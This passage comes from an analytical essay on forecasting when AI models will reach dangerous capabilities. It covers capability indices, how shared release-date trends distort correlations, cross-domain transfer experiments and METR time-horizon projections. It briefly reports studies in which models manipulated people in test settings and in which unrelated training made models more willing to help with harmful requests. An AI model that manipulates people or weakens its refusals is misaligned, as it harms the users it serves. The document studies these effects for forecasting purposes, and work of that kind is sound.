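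The backtest is encouraging about the index, but it covers only one year and one starting date, and it does not show that the index can predict when a particular skill will appear. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, a profile called "Claudiness" in another Epoch analysis. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate versions of the index for particular fields, including cyber. A model can have a value of 160 in mathematics, for instance, but a general value of only 155. If a hazard depends on one field, a forecast based on the general index would be off by the gap between the two values.

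### Evidence for more than one dimension

A single dimension of ability can't adequately describe the scores of both people and AI systems. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. A September 2026 extension of the Epoch index scores every test-taker on four abilities, which correspond roughly to these areas: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous chemical and biological knowledge fall on the scientific dimension, alongside ordinary science questions.

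The four-dimensional version predicts left-out scores considerably better than the one-dimensional index, but its data are very sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, an average of about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated fitting runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs converged on one set only after the modellers specified that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that each release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted some projected dates for AI overtaking them by months and others by years.

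This version lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The modellers tried a non-compensatory version, but the procedure never reached a stable answer. An intermediate version reached one only under heavy constraints, and it predicted worse. Because there were so few scores, the failure is weak evidence about how skills combine, and it hardly counts against the non-compensatory formula that Huang and colleagues favoured for planning problems.

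Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening. He applied principal component analysis to scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, separately for successive periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80% for the seven models released in the next six months, and to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning.

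The evidence for the decline is weak because the last period contains only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, so the remaining differences between models on them were largely noise, which doesn't correlate across tests. A real decline would matter a great deal, because a general index would be getting worse at predicting individual skills just as forecasters came to rely on it.

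His other evidence for specialisation is that, once he removes the first component from scores on five benchmarks, the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But the method alone produces almost exactly that figure. The first component is close to a plain average of the five scores, so what remains for each model must sum to roughly zero, and five quantities of equal spread that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science stay positively correlated (0.59), as do school arithmetic and coding (0.53), which fits a division between hard reasoning and routine execution, though this pattern is based on 19 models.

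When Krakauer pools the models from all periods, the first component explains more than 90% of the variance in the four benchmarks throughout. The separate periods give different results, which suggests a problem that affects nearly every figure cited so far.

### How a shared trend imitates a shared ability

Suppose two skills, finding software flaws and planning laboratory work, both improve as new models come out. Each model's score is the trend at its release date plus some noise:

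A = T + e₁ and B = T + e₂

Suppose that, across models released over several years, T has a standard deviation of 3, and each noise term has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of everything else. The covariance of A and B is then 3² = 9, and each has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so their correlation is 9/10 = 0.9. But models released on the same day all have the same T, so among them, a model's skill at finding flaws doesn't help predict its skill at planning laboratory work.

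The correlation reflects the spread of release dates more than any link between the two skills. The table gives the correlation for samples with progressively narrower spreads of dates. The last column is for a second pair of skills that really are linked, with noise terms that correlate at 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the trend in the sample | Correlation if the skills are unrelated at a given date | Correlation if they are linked (0.5) at a given date |
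|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0 (same date) | 0 | 0.50 |

When test scores come from models released over many years, it is almost impossible to tell linked skills from unrelated ones. METR's time-horizon measure, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI raises the same concern about its own correlations.

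The confusion does little harm while progress is steady, because a forecaster who wants to know when models will reach a given level of B can extend either B's trend or A's and get much the same answer. It causes errors when a model departs from the trend. Suppose a new model's release date puts T at 3, but the model scores 5 at finding flaws. A forecaster who relies on the pooled data will expect it to score 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on laboratory planning. The right expectation is still 3, so the release date predicts B better than the score on A does. If the trend rises by 2 units a year, the pooled forecast is nine months ahead of it.

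This error matters most when one skill jumps unexpectedly, because that is when people most want to know whether the others have jumped too. It can also occur when a score is lower than expected. A model that scores below expectations on coding may be exactly on trend in biology, and a forecaster who lowers the estimate for every hazard because of the coding score will predict dates that are too late.

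### Separating skill from date

The simplest remedy is to compare models released at about the same time, but this leaves few models to work with. A correlation of 0.5 among ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The differences between contemporary models are also small, so measurement error makes up more of them and lowers the correlation. A weak correlation among models from a short period may therefore reflect noisy tests rather than separate skills.

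A *partial correlation* uses all the models but removes the part of each score that release date predicts. If r_AB is the correlation between the tests, and r_At and r_Bt are their correlations with date, then

r_AB·t = (r_AB − r_At × r_Bt) / √[(1 − r_At²)(1 − r_Bt²)]

For the unrelated skills, each test correlates with date at about 0.95 and the product of the two correlations is 0.9, so the numerator is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. For the linked skills, the numerator is 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05 and the denominator is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, the true value.

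Real benchmarks behave more like the linked pair. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The trend had accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. After its removal, the first component's share of the total variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did the same with a larger, more recent dataset. His July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard covers 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main results use the 96 configurations with complete scores. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval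 is wide, from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, the drop was 24.1 points.

Model size, like release date, can make test scores look as if they reflect a shared ability. Large models outperform small ones released in the same month on most tests, so scores in a sample that mixes sizes will correlate positively even without a time trend. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Forecasters interested in the most capable systems should therefore compare large models with each other where possible.

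Newer models are better partly because developers use more computing power and better methods, which may improve both skills. Adjusting for date removes the effect of this common cause along with any coincidence. The adjusted correlation measures only how much models that are unusually good at one task for their date also tend to be unusually good at another. The unadjusted figures are still relevant for projecting a trend under steady conditions.

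A more direct check is to hide the scores on one test and predict them from scores on the others. Zhu did this for each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work or long tasks with tools. Release timing and model scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in the hidden scores. A plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%, so the general index provides a good deal of information beyond release timing.

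Splitting the other benchmarks into three factors raised the figure to 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with the simple linear methods that predicted best, and it disappeared with a different family of methods. Parallel analysis found no second factor in the same data. Zhu attributes this difference to the rule for counting factors, which requires a much larger effect than a prediction test does. The prediction test is more useful to a forecaster, and its result suggests starting with the general index and correcting it with scores from the relevant field.

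Zhu's check is limited as a guide to hazard forecasting. The benchmarks he used to predict a hidden score always included the remaining tests of paid work, so he never predicted a whole field from outside it. The hidden scores also came from the same snapshot as the rest. A stricter test would fit the relationship on models up to some date and then predict an untested skill in later ones. Ruan and colleagues came closest to this when they predicted GPT-4's agent scores from weaker models.

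### Whether hazard tests follow the general score

The most direct evidence on dangerous abilities comes from *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who were mainly concerned that developers might present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. To find out which safety tests could be misused this way, they computed a general capability score for each of a few dozen models from 12 standard benchmarks and correlated it with the results of many safety tests.

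One of these tests was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The rank correlation between general score and hazardous knowledge was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The paper reports these figures as negative because it counts hazardous knowledge as less safe. Hazardous knowledge correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training.

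For comparison, the general score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 standard benchmarks, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.84 between a benchmark and the general score. Hazardous knowledge thus followed general ability about as closely as ordinary school-style knowledge did. A forecaster could reasonably use a general index to predict a new model's scores on hazardous-knowledge questions.

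The study's models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and the researchers did not adjust for size or date, so the correlations would probably be lower among the leading models of any one month. WMDP also tests only written knowledge. Someone can answer questions about a pathogen without being able to grow it, so a high correlation for written knowledge is not evidence of a high correlation for laboratory skill.

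Correlations from small samples can also be badly wrong. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a later audit of tests for AI agents, compares scores on those tests with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For one measure from a safety test, the correlation was 0.85 with the first nine models and 0.16 once the sample grew to twenty. Other measures from the same test kept correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. Whether a safety test "tracks general capability" can therefore depend on how the tester scores it.

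General scores are of little help in predicting what a model is willing to do, as distinct from what it can do. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous capabilities, safer behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a popular ranking of general quality. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of six models in six settings where manipulation was possible. The models that manipulated most often in one setting did not reliably do so in another, and the average rank correlation was 0.055. The same paper cites an analysis of 56 benchmarks in which safety tests meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. A forecast of harm from a model acting on its own therefore needs separate evidence about behaviour, though these findings don't bear on when an ability will arrive.

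Scores for hazardous knowledge and for harm may also diverge. *FUSE* (2026) scores 12 models on hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, on resistance to harmful requests, and on the severity of their harmful answers. The correlation between knowledge and severity was 0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.85, so the link could be strong or absent.

None of these studies compares general scores with performance on practical hazard tests, such as breaking into a simulated network or guiding a novice through laboratory work, among leading models of the same date. The general index gives a reasonable first estimate of when models will acquire those abilities. But the range around that estimate can't be based on the high correlations among academic benchmarks, because practical skill may follow the index much more loosely than written knowledge does.

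## Whether skill carries over to tasks that were not tested

Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives two possible explanations for the correlation between scores on different tests, and they lead to different forecasts. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and each needs its own training. Scores still rise together because customers want all these abilities and developers pay to improve them all at once.

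To look for separate abilities, Burnham ran a principal component analysis on models with scores on at least eight recent benchmarks, estimating missing scores from the nearest matches in the data. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all the benchmarks he lists count positively towards it. The second, the "Claudiness" profile, was only borderline larger than random data would produce. Models that score high on it are better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics, than their general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

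Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The contingent reading predicts this pattern, but Burnham calls it "not very strong evidence" for that reading. He gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though they might spend that money even if training on one task helped with many others.

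The weakness in mathematics has since disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. The change fits either reading, since Anthropic may have invested in mathematics or a general improvement may have raised the score. Either way, a forecaster who expected the gap to last would have been wrong within months.

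### What each reading predicts for a hazard nobody trains for

A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice:

yearly gain on the hazardous task = τ × yearly gain in general ability + gain from direct training

Here τ is the share of general progress that carries over to the task. It is 1 in the deep world and 0 in the purest contingent world. Direct training includes training on closely related commercial skills.

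Suppose general ability rises by 10 points a year, and models need another 20 points on the hazardous task before they become dangerous. Without direct training, they get there in two years if τ is 1, four years if τ is 0.5, and eight years if τ is 0.25. But suppose τ is 0.25 and developers start training a related commercial skill, which adds 15 points a year to the hazardous one. Models then become dangerous in about 14 months, sooner than in the deep world.

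The contingent reading therefore doesn't always justify a later date. Under that reading, the date depends on what developers decide to sell. Hacking skill, for example, rose along with coding skill. Someone who wants a hazardous skill can also train an openly available model for it. Burnham expects that even in a contingent world, abilities would keep improving in all areas as long as growth and investment paid for the work.

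### Training on one subject and testing on others

Experiments can measure transfer more directly than correlations. Researchers train a model on one subject, usually mathematics, and compare its scores on other subjects before and after. They usually train it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for good answers, or *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model.

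Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that succeeded in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on one set of mathematics problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation. Its score in competition mathematics rose from 13.0% to 55.7% with reinforcement learning and to 52.0% with imitation. On a programming test, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, imitation lowered the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed at about 70%. A forecaster who saw only the mathematics scores would have expected the two models to do about equally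 well on the other tests.

The size of the transfer is less certain than its direction. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this ratio was about 80% on other reasoning tasks, but most of that comes from a single planning test on which the untrained model had scored 10.7%. In a later study, the same untrained model scored 54.3% on that test. Substituting this figure would cut the ratio to about 14%. Untrained models often fail to present answers in the form a test requires, so part of the apparent transfer may be the model learning how to respond.

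In that later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models from different families on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
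| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Scores for science, planning and tool use moved in opposite directions in the two models. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and gained little in mathematics, which left less to transfer. But results differ even for a single model. When Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on problems from the same collection, its instruction-following score rose slightly, whereas their other training had lowered it by almost seven points. The drop in refusals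 matters because training that had nothing to do with safety made both models somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by the strategies a model uses. In their simplified theory, training makes the model keep the strategies that worked on the training problems and drop the rest. Its chance of choosing a valid strategy on a new task is then

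P = π(S ∩ M) / π(S)

where S is the set of strategies that training favours, M is the set that works on the new task, and π is the probability that the untrained model would choose from a set. Suppose the untrained model uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and mathematics training favours A and B. On a task that only B can solve, the chance of choosing correctly rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3 / 0.8). On a task that only C can solve, it falls from 20% to zero.

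Real training only partly matches the theory. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but about one answer in eight used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts. The theory still explains why similarity of subject is a poor guide to transfer, since two chemistry tasks may need different strategies and a chemistry task may share one with a programming task.

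How well skill transfers can also depend on how many tries an attacker gets. On one type of puzzle outside mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Qwen's single-try success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, single-try success more than doubled, but the share solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%, a drop of two problems out of 30.

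Smaller studies point to where transfer is likely to be weak:

- For AI agents, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training in one simulated environment helped somewhat in others, but much less than in the original one, and sometimes did harm. The benefit depended heavily on the new environment.
- *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents carry over more skill from environments that are rich in information and require complex planning.
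- Transfer may run mostly one way. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on open-ended chat, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematics training did. Training with automatic checks of correctness soon stopped helping on open-ended tasks.
- *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, and found that mathematics and science suffered most from training on the other subjects.
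- There are clear successes as well. A three-billion-parameter model in *REASONING GYM* (2025) improved by 13.3% on pattern-recognition tasks and 9.1% on graph problems after training on logic alone.

The one-way pattern matters most for hazards that depend on judgement. Rapid progress in mathematics or coding is weak evidence of equally rapid progress in skills that cannot be checked automatically.

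Nearly all these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, trained on one or two subjects. Leading developers train far larger models on many subjects at once, which could increase or reduce transfer. The experiments show that τ varies from task to task and can be negative, but they can't show its value for a frontier model.

### Tests on tasks that developers have little reason to train

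Burnham proposes finding an unusual task that models have not trained on and checking whether scores on it follow general ability, which could distinguish between the two readings. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, which makes such a task hard to identify. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract more attention than others, which biases the sample.

Epoch AI has since built something close to this, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, and take notes. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reports that leading models fell far short of an expert, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, and did not improve over 30 rounds of play. The researchers took this as evidence that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", which supports the contingent reading.

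By September, this had changed. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without working out its full potential. Epoch has now banned the card, but its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* still reports that leading models' average scores exceed the median human's. Models are also learning more from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten rounds than with two.

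Such a rapid gain on a game with no commercial value looks like evidence for the deep reading, but it is not conclusive. Developers may have trained on similar games, and the test had been public since July. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is a stricter version that keeps the game secret so that developers can't prepare for it. A rise in its scores in step with the general index would be better evidence that skill carries over.

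### Matching what a task demands to what a model can do

Neither reading lets a forecaster work out which untested tasks a particular model can do. Factor analysis doesn't help much either. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, point out that if every model of a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability produces no variation and so no factor. The method therefore can't detect a skill that no current model has until some models acquire it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark designers also aim for tests that separate current models from one another and from the next few, so a general index partly reflects their choices.

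The team's alternative, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), defines the abilities in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for what a question demands. The scales cover logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual the question is, among other things. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with examples at every level. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

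The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales. In their example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability of 2 on the second scale is below the demand of 4 and its strength on the third scale does not make up for this.

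For the actual predictions, they trained a separate statistical model for each AI system to estimate its chance of success from a question's ratings. They measured accuracy by the probability that a question the system got right had received a higher estimate than one it got wrong, which would be 0.5 for guesswork. The averages, weighted towards the stronger systems, were:

- 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks
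- 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data
- 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out.

Two other methods, which used the text of the questions instead of the ratings, did worse on unfamiliar tasks (0.79 and 0.74), and their performance dropped sharply on unfamiliar benchmarks.

A score of 0.75 is useful for deciding which untested tasks deserve attention first, but it means that one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order. Accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks also fell most, by between 0.05 and 0.11, for reasoning models, which are the closest in the study to today's systems. The strongest of them was OpenAI's o1, which is long out of date. The questions included few tasks for agents, few that require much spatial reasoning, and too few that were hard enough to challenge the best models, although practical hazards are most likely to involve tasks of these kinds.

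ADeLe can also predict a model's performance only after that model has taken the tests. A forecaster could rate a hazard's component tasks on the 18 scales, find the abilities in which current models fall short, and project each of those abilities separately. The team's experiments did not test whether this works.

### When a forecaster can borrow a trend

Forecasters often have years of scores in mathematics or coding but only a few scores on the hazardous task. Using the longer trend to forecast the hazardous task is reasonable only if the evidence links the two tasks themselves. Below, "source" means the task with the long record.

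| Evidence | Does it justify borrowing the trend? |
|---|---|
| Scores correlate across models released over several years | No, because a shared upward trend would produce the same correlation |
| The tasks share a subject, or look equally hard to people | No, because they may need different strategies |
| Training on the source task improved the hazardous task in one small model | No, but it is a reason to run the experiment on larger models |
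| The same training improved the hazardous task in several model families, including large ones | Yes, at a speed reduced in line with the measured transfer |
| Both tasks make similar demands, at levels that existing tests cover | Provisionally, with a wider range of dates |
| Scores on the source task predicted how later models did on the hazardous task | Yes, until developers change what they train for |

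The last kind of evidence is the strongest because it tests the forecast that forecasters want to make. Even then, the borrowed trend shows only how fast models improve. Forecasters also need at least one score on the hazardous task, or on a close substitute, to see how far models still have to go.

The range should also be wider than the one for the source task. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of training and extended them to nearly twice the computing time. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

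If none of the evidence justifies borrowing, the forecaster can calculate dates for several values of τ. In the earlier example, values between 0.5 and 1 put the danger two to four years away, and lower values put it later. The forecast should also include some chance that the danger arrives within about a year, because developers may begin training a related skill. If there is evidence that they have begun, such as purchases of training environments for that kind of work, the forecaster should move the forecast earlier without waiting for test scores to change.

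## Projecting each task and combining the dates

After finding a trend for each component task, either from the task itself or from a related one, a forecaster extends each trend to a date and combines the dates. Time horizons keep the arithmetic simple because they have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, but the calculation still involves several choices that can move the answer by a year or more.

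### Fitting a time horizon

METR pays experienced professionals to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts the same task about six to eight times. Some tasks have graded scores, which METR turns into passes and failures by setting a cut-off based on human performance. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

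P = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by almost half.

The table shows what the curve predicts for a model with a one-hour horizon, next to the predictions of Ord's half-life formula.

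| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |
| Half-life formula | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

The two are close for short tasks but differ by a factor of more than 30 for eight-hour tasks. A forecast that depends on rare successes at long tasks is worth calculating both ways.

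When there are few long tasks, the fitted curve can give odd results because short tasks help determine where it crosses 50%. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed a few. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

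### From a horizon to a date

METR plots the horizons of frontier models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. In the original study, the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. METR trusts the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers all the models' estimates together.

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, which matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains why METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off. The data contain no sign of a slowdown, so small differences between models would produce very different ceilings.

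The projection itself takes one formula:

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from 1 hour to 40 hours takes log₂ 40 = 5.3 doublings. Published estimates of the doubling time for cyberattack tasks include 8 months and 4.7 months, which put the target 43 months and 25 months away. That is a difference of a year and a half, and it grows with the distance to the target. An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the date moves later by one doubling time, however distant the target is.

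A recent reanalysis of METR's data is fairly reassuring. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At 4.7 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to less than six months of progress.

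The formula gives the date at which models succeed at half the tasks of a given length, but a hazard often depends on one particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So knowing a task's length still leaves a lot of uncertainty about when models will manage it. With β at 0.6, the success rate on tasks of a given length takes 4.6 doublings of the horizon to rise from 20% to 80%, or about 22 months at 4.7 months per doubling. Testing models on the hazardous task itself, or a close substitute, can narrow that range considerably.

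### How the pace differs between fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, was then the best broad evidence on whether other fields follow the same trend as software. METR applied its method to published scores on nine benchmarks and made a separate estimate for Tesla's self-driving system. The time horizons it reported are out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative.

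On software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tasks done through a computer's screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Growth was not clearly slowing in any field.

A field with shorter horizons than software but the same growth rate stays a fixed time behind it. At one doubling every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap is a lag of 21 to 27 months, which matches METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. The forecaster can take the software date and add two years. A field that grows more slowly falls further behind each year, so adding a fixed delay would not be enough. At the self-driving rate, the 5.3 doublings from 1 hour to 40 hours would take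 almost nine years.

Whether a fixed delay lasts depends on its cause. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its designers, and better tools might fix that quickly. METR had data on too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate. It also suspected that researchers choose benchmarks on which they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster and more universal than it is. None of the benchmarks tested a hazard directly. METR listed tests of exploiting software flaws and following laboratory protocols as possible future work.

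In some fields, a time horizon is the wrong measure because longer tasks aren't harder for AI. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs, so a "price horizon" would also have been meaningless. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28% (β below 0.25). A forecaster can apply the same check to a hazard's component tasks and project the plain success rate for those that fail.

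Task length can be an unreliable guide to difficulty even within software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship between length and difficulty to curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty rose steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needed much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The researchers don't dispute the overall exponential trend, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the data should follow the same relationship. Future doublings would come faster if difficulty levelled off again at those lengths, or more slowly if it rose steeply.

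### Horizons in late 2026

For most of 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR could measure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228, including 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. It had measured human completion times for only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. On this set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729.

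Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which revisits a forecast that proved too low within weeks, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress even at a fast pace. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end was an extrapolation. METR also found that leaving out the tasks it had published cut the estimate by 40%, to about 7 hours, mainly because of a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. In May, METR began warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

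METR responded with new evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker where the work requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

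Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour working month takes only about two more doublings, or seven months at that pace. In 2025, METR projected from the longer trend that AI would reach month-long software tasks in mid-2029, as a central estimate, but noted that the faster recent trend would move the date to 2027.

A month-long horizon may mean less than it appears to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most jobs that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. They involve colleagues, changing requirements and knowledge of earlier work. METR's tasks leave most of that out so that a computer can score them.

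The gap between tests and ordinary work could be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from companies' own data on internal work with METR-style estimates for the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon was 33 times shorter and Google's was 41 times shorter. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measuring them. If it is right, the gap is about five doublings. The gap may also change, since Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had predicted. For a hazard that resembles messy professional work more than a self-contained exercise, the forecast date should be later than the one projected from the headline trend.

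### Which models to include in the trend

The choice of starting year affects the projection more than any detail of the curve. The doubling times below come from METR's January 2026 analysis.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 1 hour to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 34 months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 23 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 16 months |

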